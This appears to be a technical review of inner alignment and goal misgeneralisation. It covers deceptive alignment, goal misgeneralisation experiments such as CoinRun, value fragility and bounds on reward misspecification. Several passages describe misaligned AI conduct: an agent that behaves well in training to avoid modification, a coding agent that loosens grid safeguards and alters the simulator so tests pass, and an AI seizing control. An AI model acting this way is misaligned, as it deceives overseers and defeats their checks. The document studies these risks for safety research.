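- In *instrumental alignment*, advancing the base objective is a means to the mesa-objective. A robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors until it comes across a plant pot full of soil.
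- In *approximate alignment*, the network can't represent the base objective exactly, so its version contains errors.
- In *suboptimality alignment*, a mistake makes a system with a different objective behave well. A robot that minimises the amount of stuff in existence might clean a room because it wrongly treats vacuumed dirt as gone forever.

Side-effect and instrumental alignment are both special cases of *proxy alignment*, in which the system promotes something that raises both objectives in training.

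*Deceptive alignment* is a form of instrumental alignment in which the system does well in training to avoid modification. In one example, an agent crosses a grid five times, and training can modify it after each of the first two crossings, but not later. The base objective rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first crossing, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two crossings, it keeps its objective and reaches B on the other three. Deceptive alignment requires that the agent's objective extend beyond the current crossing, and that the agent have some model of what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end.

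### Four senses of "small change"

A mesa-objective could be close to the base objective in at least four senses:

- **A short edit:** changing a few words of the base objective's description gives the mesa-objective.
- **A small weight change:** a slight adjustment to the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, would turn one objective into the other.
- **Agreement in training:** the two objectives rank outcomes almost identically in the training situations.
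- **Agreement everywhere:** they rank outcomes almost identically in every situation the system could meet.

Developers who use a system in new conditions need agreement everywhere, and none of the other three guarantees it.

Changing "maximise" to "minimise" is a short edit that reverses an objective's ranking of outcomes. How short an edit is depends on the vocabulary used to describe the objective. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Value systematization* that we should judge how simple a value is relative to the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world.

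A small change in weights can reverse an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent maximises a score equal to 0.01 times the number of coins it collects. Changing the weight to −0.01 makes the agent avoid coins instead of seeking them, because a maximiser acts on any difference in score, however small. Conversely, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves the network's output the same. Ngo also doubts that distance between weights is a good measure, because training might preserve most of a system's goals while changing which are ends and which are means.

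The robot that searched for red things instead of ripe fruit had an objective that matched the base objective only in training. In a similar example from Hubinger and colleagues, the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" give identical scores in mazes where every door is red, but they conflict in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

Training may fail to produce the intended objective even when the data show what it is. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light. The reward arrives ten seconds after the press, which shows that it is for the light, but training that selects agents by their behaviour can't use this delay to tell the two agents apart.

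Training therefore usually eliminates a reversed objective, even though reversing an objective is a tiny edit, but it can leave "something red" in place. It can also leave an objective that is nothing like the base objective. For example, no short edit turns "keep the floors clean" into "minimise the amount of stuff in existence". A deceptive system's objective could be almost anything.

### Edits to a compositional objective

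When an objective is compositional, we can say more precisely what a short edit would change. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every room that is clean in the morning and loses 5 for every object it breaks. It trains in single-storey offices with ten rooms, nothing breakable, and enough time to clean everything.

The robot then moves to an office with two floors of five rooms each. It has time to clean eight rooms if it steers around the vases, or ten if it knocks over two of them. The new office also has large plant pots, and the robot can now empty its own dust bag. The table shows what it would do with the correct objective and with five edited ones.

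| Edit | What the robot maximises | What it does in the new office | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean rooms − 5 × breakages | Cleans eight rooms carefully | 8 |
| Delete a component | Clean rooms | Cleans ten rooms and breaks two vases | 0 |
| Reweight a component | Clean rooms − 0.5 × breakages | Cleans ten rooms and breaks two vases | 0 |
| Replace a component with something correlated | Dust in the bag − 5 × breakages | Vacuums soil from the plant pots all night | 0 |
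| Turn a means into an end | Sweepings of a dusty room − 5 × breakages | Sweeps one room, scatters the dust and repeats | 1 |
| Narrow the scope | Clean rooms on the ground floor − 5 × breakages | Cleans five rooms | 5 |

All six robots score 10 every night in training. How much a reweighting matters depends on the choices available. In this office, any penalty above 1 point per vase leads to the same behaviour as the correct penalty of 5, but a change from 1.1 to 0.9 would result in two broken vases.

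Making sweeping an end rather than a means produces side-effect alignment, because sweeping makes rooms clean. Changing the goal from clean rooms to dust in the bag produces instrumental alignment, because cleaning fills the bag. Deleting or reweighting a component could be approximate alignment if the network were too small to represent the full objective. But here the robot never had a chance to break anything in training, so nothing in the data determined the penalty for breaking things.

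Hubinger and colleagues' list has no separate category for narrowing the scope, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. In his example, an AI system learns to acquire resources and then receives further training in which money is the only resource. "Acquire money" earns just as much reward in that training, and may replace the broader value if it is simpler.

Suboptimality and deceptive alignment explain how a system with a very different objective could still behave well in training. Neither corresponds to any particular change to the training objective.

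### Why training might favour a proxy

A system can save computation by pursuing a good proxy for the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them brains that care about food, company and avoiding pain. If people cared only about passing on their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later. They offer this only as an analogy. If it holds, a trained system might value many things for their own sake that were originally only means to the base objective, and its own objective would then differ from the base objective by much more than one small change.

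A proxy may also be easier to represent than the base objective. There are more pseudo-aligned objectives than correct ones, so some of them are probably simpler. If we write objectives as strings of ones and zeros, there are about a million strings shorter than 20 digits, and each extra digit doubles that number. Hubinger and colleagues argue that ruling out every simpler alternative therefore gets exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex.

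This is a reason to prefer a base objective with a short composition rule. But the number of rival objectives exaggerates how hard they are to rule out, because one situation can eliminate many of them. For example, training in a single office with vases would expose every objective that ignores breakages. It is harder to anticipate which situations will matter.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

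In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

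An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it quite often by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

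- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese moved, the agent still went to the corner. Even when the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.
- Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
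- A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) added examples from a wider range of systems. In one game, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents that trained on games of 100 steps didn't make this mistake.

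In another game, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree, and only much later learned to leave enough standing.

The researchers also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of working out sums with two unknown numbers. In each example, the model had to ask the user for the unknowns. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

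Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had built. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do this by following an expert partner. When the partner went in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its own negative rewards throughout, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

Each of these failures resembles one of the edits.

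| System | Intended goal | Apparent goal in the test | Nearest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Reach the coin | Go right | Replace with something correlated |
| Maze agent | Reach the yellow line | Reach something yellow | Delete a component |
| Chest opener | Open chests | Collect keys | Turn a means into an end |
| Apple collector | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Turn a means into an end |
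| Tree cutter | Chop sustainably | Chop as fast as possible | Delete a component |
| Gopher | Ask only for what is unknown | Always ask something first | Turn a means into an end |
| Sphere visitor | Visit the spheres in order | Follow the partner | Turn a means into an end |

Another possible case, from Shah and colleagues, is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative without the condition about harm. But the people who judged its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so some of them may have rewarded such advice, in which case the fault would lie in the training objective.

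These experiments don't show how common goal misgeneralisation is, because the researchers designed most of them to produce it. The systems are also old and mostly very simple. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses a coin-collecting agent as its example. It adds that a system can learn the wrong goal from a base objective that is itself wrong. This matters for language models, whose base objective is often the score of an imperfect reward model.

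More recent work on language models fits the general pattern. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' Deep Value Benchmark, models usually prioritized style over value, though they learned from a prompt rather than through training. In emergent misalignment, a model learns something broader than its training examples require.

### An edit, or an observer's description?

Any objective can be described as the training objective plus some change. Saying that a system learned a changed version of the training objective is therefore uninformative unless the change can be stated briefly and predicts behaviour in situations that the observer didn't use to find it. The same test applies to philosophers' redescriptions of value.

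We can describe the CoinRun agent's objective, "go right", as "reach the coin" with one part replaced. But the agent may have learned to go right without ever representing coins, in which case it had no more accurate goal to change. The description would be more informative if other parts of the base objective had survived. The agent that hoarded shields, for example, still collected some apples.

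Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system in a given setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing the corresponding task well. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, so on this definition a system need not have one true goal. They avoid claims about what happens inside the system and don't require it to represent the goal internally. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

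One test of whether behaviour is goal-directed compares how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be if it were following fixed reactions. In a small grid, the test assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 6.7% to one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it yields a range of possible goals rather than a single one.

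The CoinRun agent's two parts learned different proxies, which makes a single edited objective less plausible. The *actor* chose the agent's moves, and the *critic* estimated future reward during training. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, although the critic rated the positions beyond it lower.

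In some systems, the difference between the system's objective and the training objective could lie in one component. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned world model and a learned reward model. Researchers could look for the difference in the reward model. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. Many systems have no separate reward model, so the paper uses the broader concept of *internally represented goals*, which includes implicit representations that play a similar role.

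### Many drives instead of one objective

*Shard theory* holds that a trained system has many separate drives, or shards, rather than a single objective. Different shards become active in different contexts, and the system's behaviour depends on how they interact. A commenter on *Value systematization* sketches how training could produce them. In this account, a system that can't yet reason in general learns a collection of behaviours, each of which promotes the base objective only in certain contexts.

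A CoinRun agent might have one drive to go right, another to jump when a monster is close, and a weaker one to touch coins directly in front of it. Together these drives produce a high score in training, but none of them is the training objective, "reach the coin", with a small change.

If the strengths of the drives added up, with the same weights in every context, they would form one additive objective. The disagreement is therefore about interactions. Suppose a drive towards coins is active only when the agent sees a wall nearby. A rule describing the agent's behaviour would then need a term for coins and walls together. With many such conditions, the rule could become as long as a list of situations.

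### Values that absorb other values

Ngo is sympathetic to shard theory, but thinks it overlooks how drives might change as a system becomes more capable. In what he calls *value systematization*, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to how general relativity made Newton's mechanics a special case. His clearest human example is someone who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian who cares mainly about total welfare. If this person used to value honesty for its own sake, they may now lie whenever lying does more good.

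An AI system might begin with values such as obedience, curiosity and appearing trustworthy. Ngo worries that it could combine curiosity with a liking for new tools into a general desire for power. It could also combine human morality with cooperation between AI systems into benevolence towards everyone. He thinks the outcome depends on the balance between simplicity and *conservatism*, the tendency to keep existing values. He accepts that the idea is very speculative. People rarely systematise their tastes in food, and he expects AI systems may systematise less than people do.

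The commenter objects that an agent with three values has no reason to replace them with a simpler one that it doesn't yet care about. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might find that improving the whole economy is a convenient way to help them, but it would remain a means to that end. In the commenter's view, people lose track of the original reason only because their values drift.

Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to be worth preserving exactly. Someone with two moral rules may have no way to settle a conflict between them until they find a deeper principle. Another commenter suggests that they could instead add an exception stating which rule takes priority in that case, as chess experts refine their rules with experience. The rules would then become longer and more detailed, which is the opposite of systematization.

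If Ngo is right, the mesa-objective could start close to the base objective and later move away from it without any visible change in behaviour. In the terms of the robot example, the edit turns honesty from an end into a means to influence, and the system will behave the same as long as honesty remains useful.

### Agents made of smaller agents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a mathematical account of how sub-agents could combine. They represent an agent by the probability P(o) it assigns to each outcome o, and treat the logarithm of that probability as the agent's utility. To combine sub-agents, they multiply the probabilities, each raised to the power of the sub-agent's weight β, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

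log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + β₂ log P₂(o) + … − a constant.

The whole agent's utility is therefore an additive combination of its sub-agents' utilities. A sub-agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

Suppose two sub-agents, with equal weights, have the following probabilities for a day out. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

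| | Picnic | Museum | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Second sub-agent | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Combined | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Combining the sub-agents makes the picnic they both favour more likely. Each sub-agent's expected utility, by its own standard, rises from −0.54 to −0.51. Lee and colleagues prove that the sub-agents cannot both benefit when there are only two outcomes. For example, if two equally weighted sub-agents give a picnic 80% and 60%, the combination gives it 71%, which is better for the sub-agent that gave it 60% and worse for the one that gave it 80%.

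They also prove a limit on small perturbations. Suppose we split an agent into sub-agents that are almost copies of it. If any of their differences correlate with how likely the whole agent considers the outcomes, the sub-agents can't all benefit from joining when those differences are small enough. For example, the combined agent above gives the picnic 90%. If we split it into sub-agents that give the picnic 92% and about 88%, the first loses 0.063 from joining and the second gains 0.064.

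The condition about correlation matters because, if the sub-agents differ only over the museum and the beach, which the whole agent finds equally likely, both can benefit however small their differences are. Lee and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't rule out benefits for all the sub-agents when the differences are large.

This theorem compares a whole agent with its parts. The training objective doesn't appear in it, so it doesn't limit how close a mesa-objective can be to the base objective. At most, it suggests that if a network consisted of sub-agents that all benefited from being together, they would usually differ noticeably from the whole. A network need not have such parts, because training selects it for its output.

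Finding sub-agents by calculation wouldn't show that a network contains them either. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their framework can be split into any number of different sub-agents, which they say needn't correspond to identifiable circuits or personas in a real network. As with compositionality, some decomposition always exists, so only a short and predictive one would tell us much.

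The framework predicts that if developers strengthen a benevolent persona but allow only a small change in the model's overall behaviour, an opposing persona must gain weight to compensate. This assumes that no friendly persona loses weight, and that the strengthened persona would otherwise change behaviour more than the limit allows. Developers who want the model's behaviour to change more can relax the limit.

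### Evidence that could decide between them

These accounts make different predictions about a system in unfamiliar situations.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One edited objective | A short edit predicts behaviour even when several things change at once |
| Many context-bound drives | Behaviour depends on which familiar cues are present, and may not fit any single ranking of outcomes |
| Systematised values | Earlier values give way when they conflict with a simpler one |
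| Combined sub-agents | Changing one part's weight shifts the probabilities as the formula predicts |

Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how many of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralisation when they change. This approach could be extended to test whether an agent's objective is a small edit of the training objective. Researchers could train an agent on a known objective while keeping ten features of its environment fixed. They could then change each feature separately, find the shortest edit to the objective that explains the agent's behaviour, and use it to predict the agent's behaviour in the 45 cases where two features change together. Accurate predictions would support a single edited objective. If the agent's preferences reversed whenever a familiar cue appeared, context-bound drives would be a better explanation.

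To test for combined sub-agents, researchers would need to identify the parts before using the formula, for example by finding a direction in the model's activations for each one. Otherwise they could choose the parts to fit the results.

To test for systematization, researchers could repeatedly put a system in situations during training where honesty no longer serves the broader value that may have absorbed it. If the system starts to lie in those situations, honesty has probably become a means to that value. Continued honesty would be harder to interpret, because a deceptively aligned system might tell the truth whenever a situation looked like a test. Researchers would then need evidence from inside the network about why the system was honest.

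## When does a small change to an objective do great harm?

Some short edits to the cleaning robot's objective would do no harm, while others would lead it to break vases. The harm depends on which outcomes the edit affects, how the components of value combine, and how hard the system pursues the edited objective.

### When every outcome has nearly the right value

A small change to an objective does little harm if the change is small for every outcome. Suppose a wrong utility function V differs from the true one, U, by at most e on every outcome. Then the outcome chosen using V is worse than the best available one by at most 2e, measured by U. To prove this, let a be the best available outcome according to U, and b the best according to V.

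- U(a) ≤ V(a) + e, because the functions differ by at most e at a.
- V(a) ≤ V(b), because b has the highest score under V.
- V(b) ≤ U(b) + e, because the functions differ by at most e at b.

Putting these together gives U(a) ≤ U(b) + 2e.

The loss can be as large as 2e. For example, if two hotels are worth 10 and 8 but V assigns 9 to both, then e is 1, and choosing the worse one loses 2. The result also covers lotteries, because averaging can't make the difference between U and V exceed e. For an agent that collects rewards over time, an error of e at every step can add up to e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the limit on the loss becomes 2e/(1 − γ), or 200e when γ = 0.99. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves limits of this type for reward functions.

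An error that is small compared with the reward for reaching a goal can still be large compared with what the agent can earn per step. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the agent then needs about 1,000 steps to get back there, so it can earn about 0.1 per step on average. The designers also mistakenly give it 5 per step for standing at the door that leads to the goal, so it will stand there forever. The mistaken reward is a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but 50 times the best average reward per step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that slightly rewarding a means as if it were an end can cause severe misalignment in an example like this. The 2e limit still holds, but e is 5 here, so the limit is 10 per step, which is 100 times the most the agent can lose.

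### Errors on rare outcomes

The proof assumes that V is nearly right at b, the outcome that V itself picks out. Developers can check V only on a sample of outcomes, and b may be unlike any of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an agent that controls two railway switches.

| What the trains do | True value | Value according to the agent |
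|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn, and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent values three of the four outcomes correctly but still crashes the trains. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 outcomes, so an agent that misvalues only one would pass a test that allows one error per million, and could still crash the trains.

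Cross and colleagues call a wrong utility function *catastrophic* if maximising it ever more strongly drives the expected true value down to its minimum. They prove that when people consider no outcome perfect, a single error is enough to make a function catastrophic. If some outcomes are perfect, the function must also undervalue all of them, which takes more errors. In a world that varies continuously, a function can be catastrophic even if it is as accurate as we like on any share of outcomes short of all of them. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the true function at the worst outcome.

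These theorems show that such functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues admit that their spiked function isn't very natural, and they expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

The danger from rare errors also depends on how many options the agent considers. If one option in a million has a falsely perfect score, an agent that takes the best of 100 random options will find one about 0.01% of the time, while an agent that takes the best of ten million will almost always find one.

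### Deleting a component

Suppose an AI system divides a budget of 10 between two components, a and b, and its objective leaves out b. It spends everything on a. How much harm this does depends on the true composition rule.

| True value | At the best split | With b deleted | Budget that would do as well, if split correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| √a + √b | 4.47 | 3.16 | 5 |
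| a × b | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| The smaller of a and b | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column makes the rows comparable, since their values are on different scales. Deleting b is as bad as losing half the budget with square roots, and as bad as losing all of it with the product or the minimum.

Deleting b loses nothing in the first row only because a and b are equally valuable there. If the true value were a + 3b, deleting b would reduce it from 30 to 10.

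The first row is protected by how its score behaves when a component runs out, not by additivity alone. As b falls from 1 unit to zero, √b falls by only 1, but log b falls without limit. The score log a + log b is also additive, and it ranks the splits in the same order as a × b as long as neither component is zero.

Getting the composition rule wrong can do just as much harm. Suppose the true value is a × b and the system maximises 1.01a + b. It has both components and nearly equal weights, but it puts all 10 units into a, for a true value of zero. A system with the right kind of rule and a poor weight does quite well. If it maximises a × √b, it puts 6.67 units into a and 3.33 into b, for a true value of 22.2 out of a possible 25.

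Cross and colleagues prove that an objective can reward more of every component and still do badly by trading them off wrongly. If improving one component of an outcome would mean worsening another, some objective of this kind leads to that outcome, however little people value it. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

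This theorem allows extremely wrong trade-offs, such as valuing satisfaction at a millionth of its worth, so it doesn't show that small errors in the weights are dangerous. But a developer could easily write the objective 1.01a + b.

### Objectives that omit something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines more generally what happens when an objective omits components. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot maximises an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute always leaves fewer resources for the others.

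If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the robot could reduce it further to improve an attribute that the objective includes.

The final state need not be terrible. In one of their examples, a website recommends content, and its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, the website ends up with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A website that started with 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, would have done better to change nothing.

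Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person below it if

- moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level; and
- at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is also necessary for such a guarantee to hold for every incomplete objective. Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy it. For example, suppose a and b both start at 0, their sum can't exceed 0, and the person's utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b). A robot that maximizes only a will lower b to raise a. The person's utility starts at −2, then falls to −3.1 after the robot moves one unit from b to a, and to −148 after five. This utility function is additive, so additivity doesn't prevent this harm. But if b can't fall below −1, utility never falls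 below −3.1.

If the utility were a + b instead, taking from b to increase a would never matter, and the first condition would fail. The first row of the budget table shows this case.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies:

- **Limit side effects.** If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present level, and weighs the others as the person does, any improvement in its objective is a real improvement. The difficulty is to hold attributes constant when nobody has listed them.
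- **Keep updating the objective.** At each stage, the person mentions the attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resources, and changes the list as priorities shift. The robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or prevent the person from changing its objective.
- **Do both.** At each stage the robot trades off only the attributes that currently matter most and least, and holds the rest constant. If returns diminish and the constraint is suitably shaped, this leads to the best possible state.

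To illustrate the third remedy, suppose someone's utility is √a + √b + √c, and they start with 9, 1 and 2 units. The robot first balances a and b, giving 5, 5 and 2. It then balances a and c, giving 3.5, 5 and 3.5, and then a and b again, giving 4.25, 4.25 and 3.5. The amounts are approaching 4 each, the best split, though the robot's objective never includes all three components. The person has to describe only one trade-off at a time, but each description must be correct.

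The model also assumes that b is never a by-product of pursuing a. If growing food always created attractive countryside, an objective that mentioned only food would still produce it. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) discusses when maximising a substitute for the true utility function is harmful, and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth pointed out that the model considers only objectives that leave attributes out, not simplified ones that include them all.

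### Measuring the distance between rewards

A useful measure would express how far apart two reward functions are as a single number, and a small distance would guarantee a small loss. The ordinary distance between their values doesn't provide this guarantee, because a tiny change in values can reverse an agent's behaviour, as in the example of the coins. A large distance can also be harmless, since multiplying a reward function by 1,000 doesn't change any decision.

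Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of measures that avoid this problem:

1. Remove differences that never affect which behaviour is better. In a single choice between options, for example, adding 10 to every option makes no difference.
2. Divide each reward function by its overall size, so that multiplying it by a positive number makes no difference either.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

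The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all behaviours the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that rises to nearly 1 when the rankings are opposite.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent switches to any behaviour that the wrong reward function rates at least as highly, then

true loss ≤ K × (best possible true reward − worst possible true reward) × distance.

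K is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of the measure. They also prove that some switch that the wrong reward function permits causes a loss at least proportional to the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both bounds differs from theirs by at most constant factors.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one version of the measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. In a simulation of a robot arm, the measure put four alternative rewards in the expected order, but its distance estimates were much too high. It gave about 0.9 for a reward function whose real distance from the true one was zero.

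What counts as a small distance depends on K, which can be large. Suppose an agent makes one choice among 10,000 options, whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The wrong reward function matches the true values except that it gives the worst option 1.01, so the agent picks that option. If we use ordinary straight-line distance in the last two steps, the two functions are about 0.02 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. If we measure size and distance by the largest single value instead, the distance is close to 1. Both versions satisfy the theorem, but K is at least 57 for the first.

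Calculating the distance also requires the true reward function. Researchers can therefore use the distance to compare learning methods on reward functions they wrote themselves, but not to check a language model against human values that nobody has written down.

### Is human value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worth almost nothing. He gave three examples of a mind with nearly all human values:

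- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it forever.
- A mind that values feelings, but not what they are about, feels that it has made discoveries and helped its friends without doing either.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky claimed that some single omissions would destroy all value, not that every omission would. He thinks some components of value are like a and b in a × b, where the product is zero if either is zero. Consciousness is the most convincing case, since many people think that a universe nobody experiences would be worthless whatever else it contained. Boredom is a less clear case, because someone could think that endlessly repeating a wonderful experience wastes most of the universe's potential but is still better than nothing.

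The idea that value is fragile combines several claims, which could be true or false separately:

- If one agent shapes the future intensely by its values, the result is worth little according to slightly different values.
- Agents who start with slightly different values would still disagree after careful reflection.
- Powerful AI systems will in fact pursue their values that intensely.
- The result would be just as bad if many agents with slightly different values shared control.

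For example, many different starting points might lead to the same values after reflection, even if small differences that remained would be disastrous.

The standard example, an AI system that fills the universe with paperclips, supports the first claim less than it seems to, because wanting paperclips isn't a slight variation on human values. A closer test would be a system that tries to be helpful, honest and harmless but has a slightly odd idea of honesty. It is much less clear how hard that system would have to pursue this idea before the results became terrible.

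Fragility also isn't necessary for an AI system to seize power. A system that would get 99% of what it wants from a world run by people might still take control for the last 1%, if it could do so easily and without breaking any rule it cares about. Fragility matters more when taking control is risky, because the system has more to gain by trying if slightly different values make a human-run future almost worthless to it.

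*On the fragility of values* offers a partial reconciliation. Suppose a system maximises U + W, where U is the true utility function and W is an irrelevant term that varies by at most one unit. As in the 2e proof, the system can lose at most one unit of U. If one unit is a small part of what is at stake, the result will be good. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them, but fairly robust once they are fully defined. Leaving out a component changes the definition only slightly but may enormously change the value of some outcomes.

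A reply to the post adds that the world may still contain something an objective leaves out. Nobody tries to maximise carbon dioxide, but the modern economy produces a lot of it. And if people want something only as a means, a system that has all their ultimate values doesn't need a separate component for it. The reply suggests autonomy as an example, though many people would say they value it for its own sake.

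### How much power the system has

The case for fragility is strongest when the components of value are worthless without each other and the system is powerful enough to use up whatever its objective omits. An objective that is harmful in such a system can be useful in a weaker one. Suppose the true value is a × b, the budget starts with 1 unit in a and 9 in b, and the system is built to maximize only a.

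| Units moved from b to a | Split | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 5 and 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 7 and 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 10 and 0 | 0 |

A system that could move only four units would be ideal. The same pattern occurs in reward models whose scores stop tracking quality when the models select from too many answers.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a related result Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline is an AI system that acts without knowledge of the world or people's wishes, and so achieves little, good or bad. They prove that even if developers can convey very little about what they want, optimising some objective to a limited extent does better than this baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to every objective, and developers can't use it to work out when to stop optimising. In practice, developers often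 limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its behaviour before tuning.

Their example of the opposite danger is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would lead to fewer outages, and then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. The grid would then be at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

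Cross and colleagues suggest building systems that don't maximise, such as *quantilisers*, which choose at random from the top-scoring share of the options. If a quantiliser chooses from the top 1%, and one option in a million is a disaster with a falsely high score, the chance of choosing a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. However, the quantiliser will also usually miss the best option.

Sharing control between systems can help when they make different mistakes. If one system spends half the budget on a and another spends the other half on b, together they produce 5 of each, which is the best split, even though each system's objective omits a component. But sharing control achieves nothing if both systems omit b, perhaps because they learned from the same data, just as a universe divided between paperclips and staples is no better for people than one full of paperclips.

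Diminishing returns can protect a component that the system undervalues. A system that maximises √a + 0.1√b spends about 1% of its budget on b. That is about 0.1 units of a budget of 10, and about 100 million units of a budget of 10 billion. A system that maximises 1.01a + b spends nothing on b, however large its budget is. In the omitted-attributes theorem, diminishing returns in the *person's* utility had the opposite effect, because they made each further loss of a neglected attribute more harmful. Neither kind makes a system spend anything on a component missing from its objective.

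### Finding and correcting errors

Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes a safe objective must contain, if a very capable agent is going to maximise it:

information in bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far the required level of safety exceeds what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. For example, if the required level is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves 0.01 (including an allowance for its variability), D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

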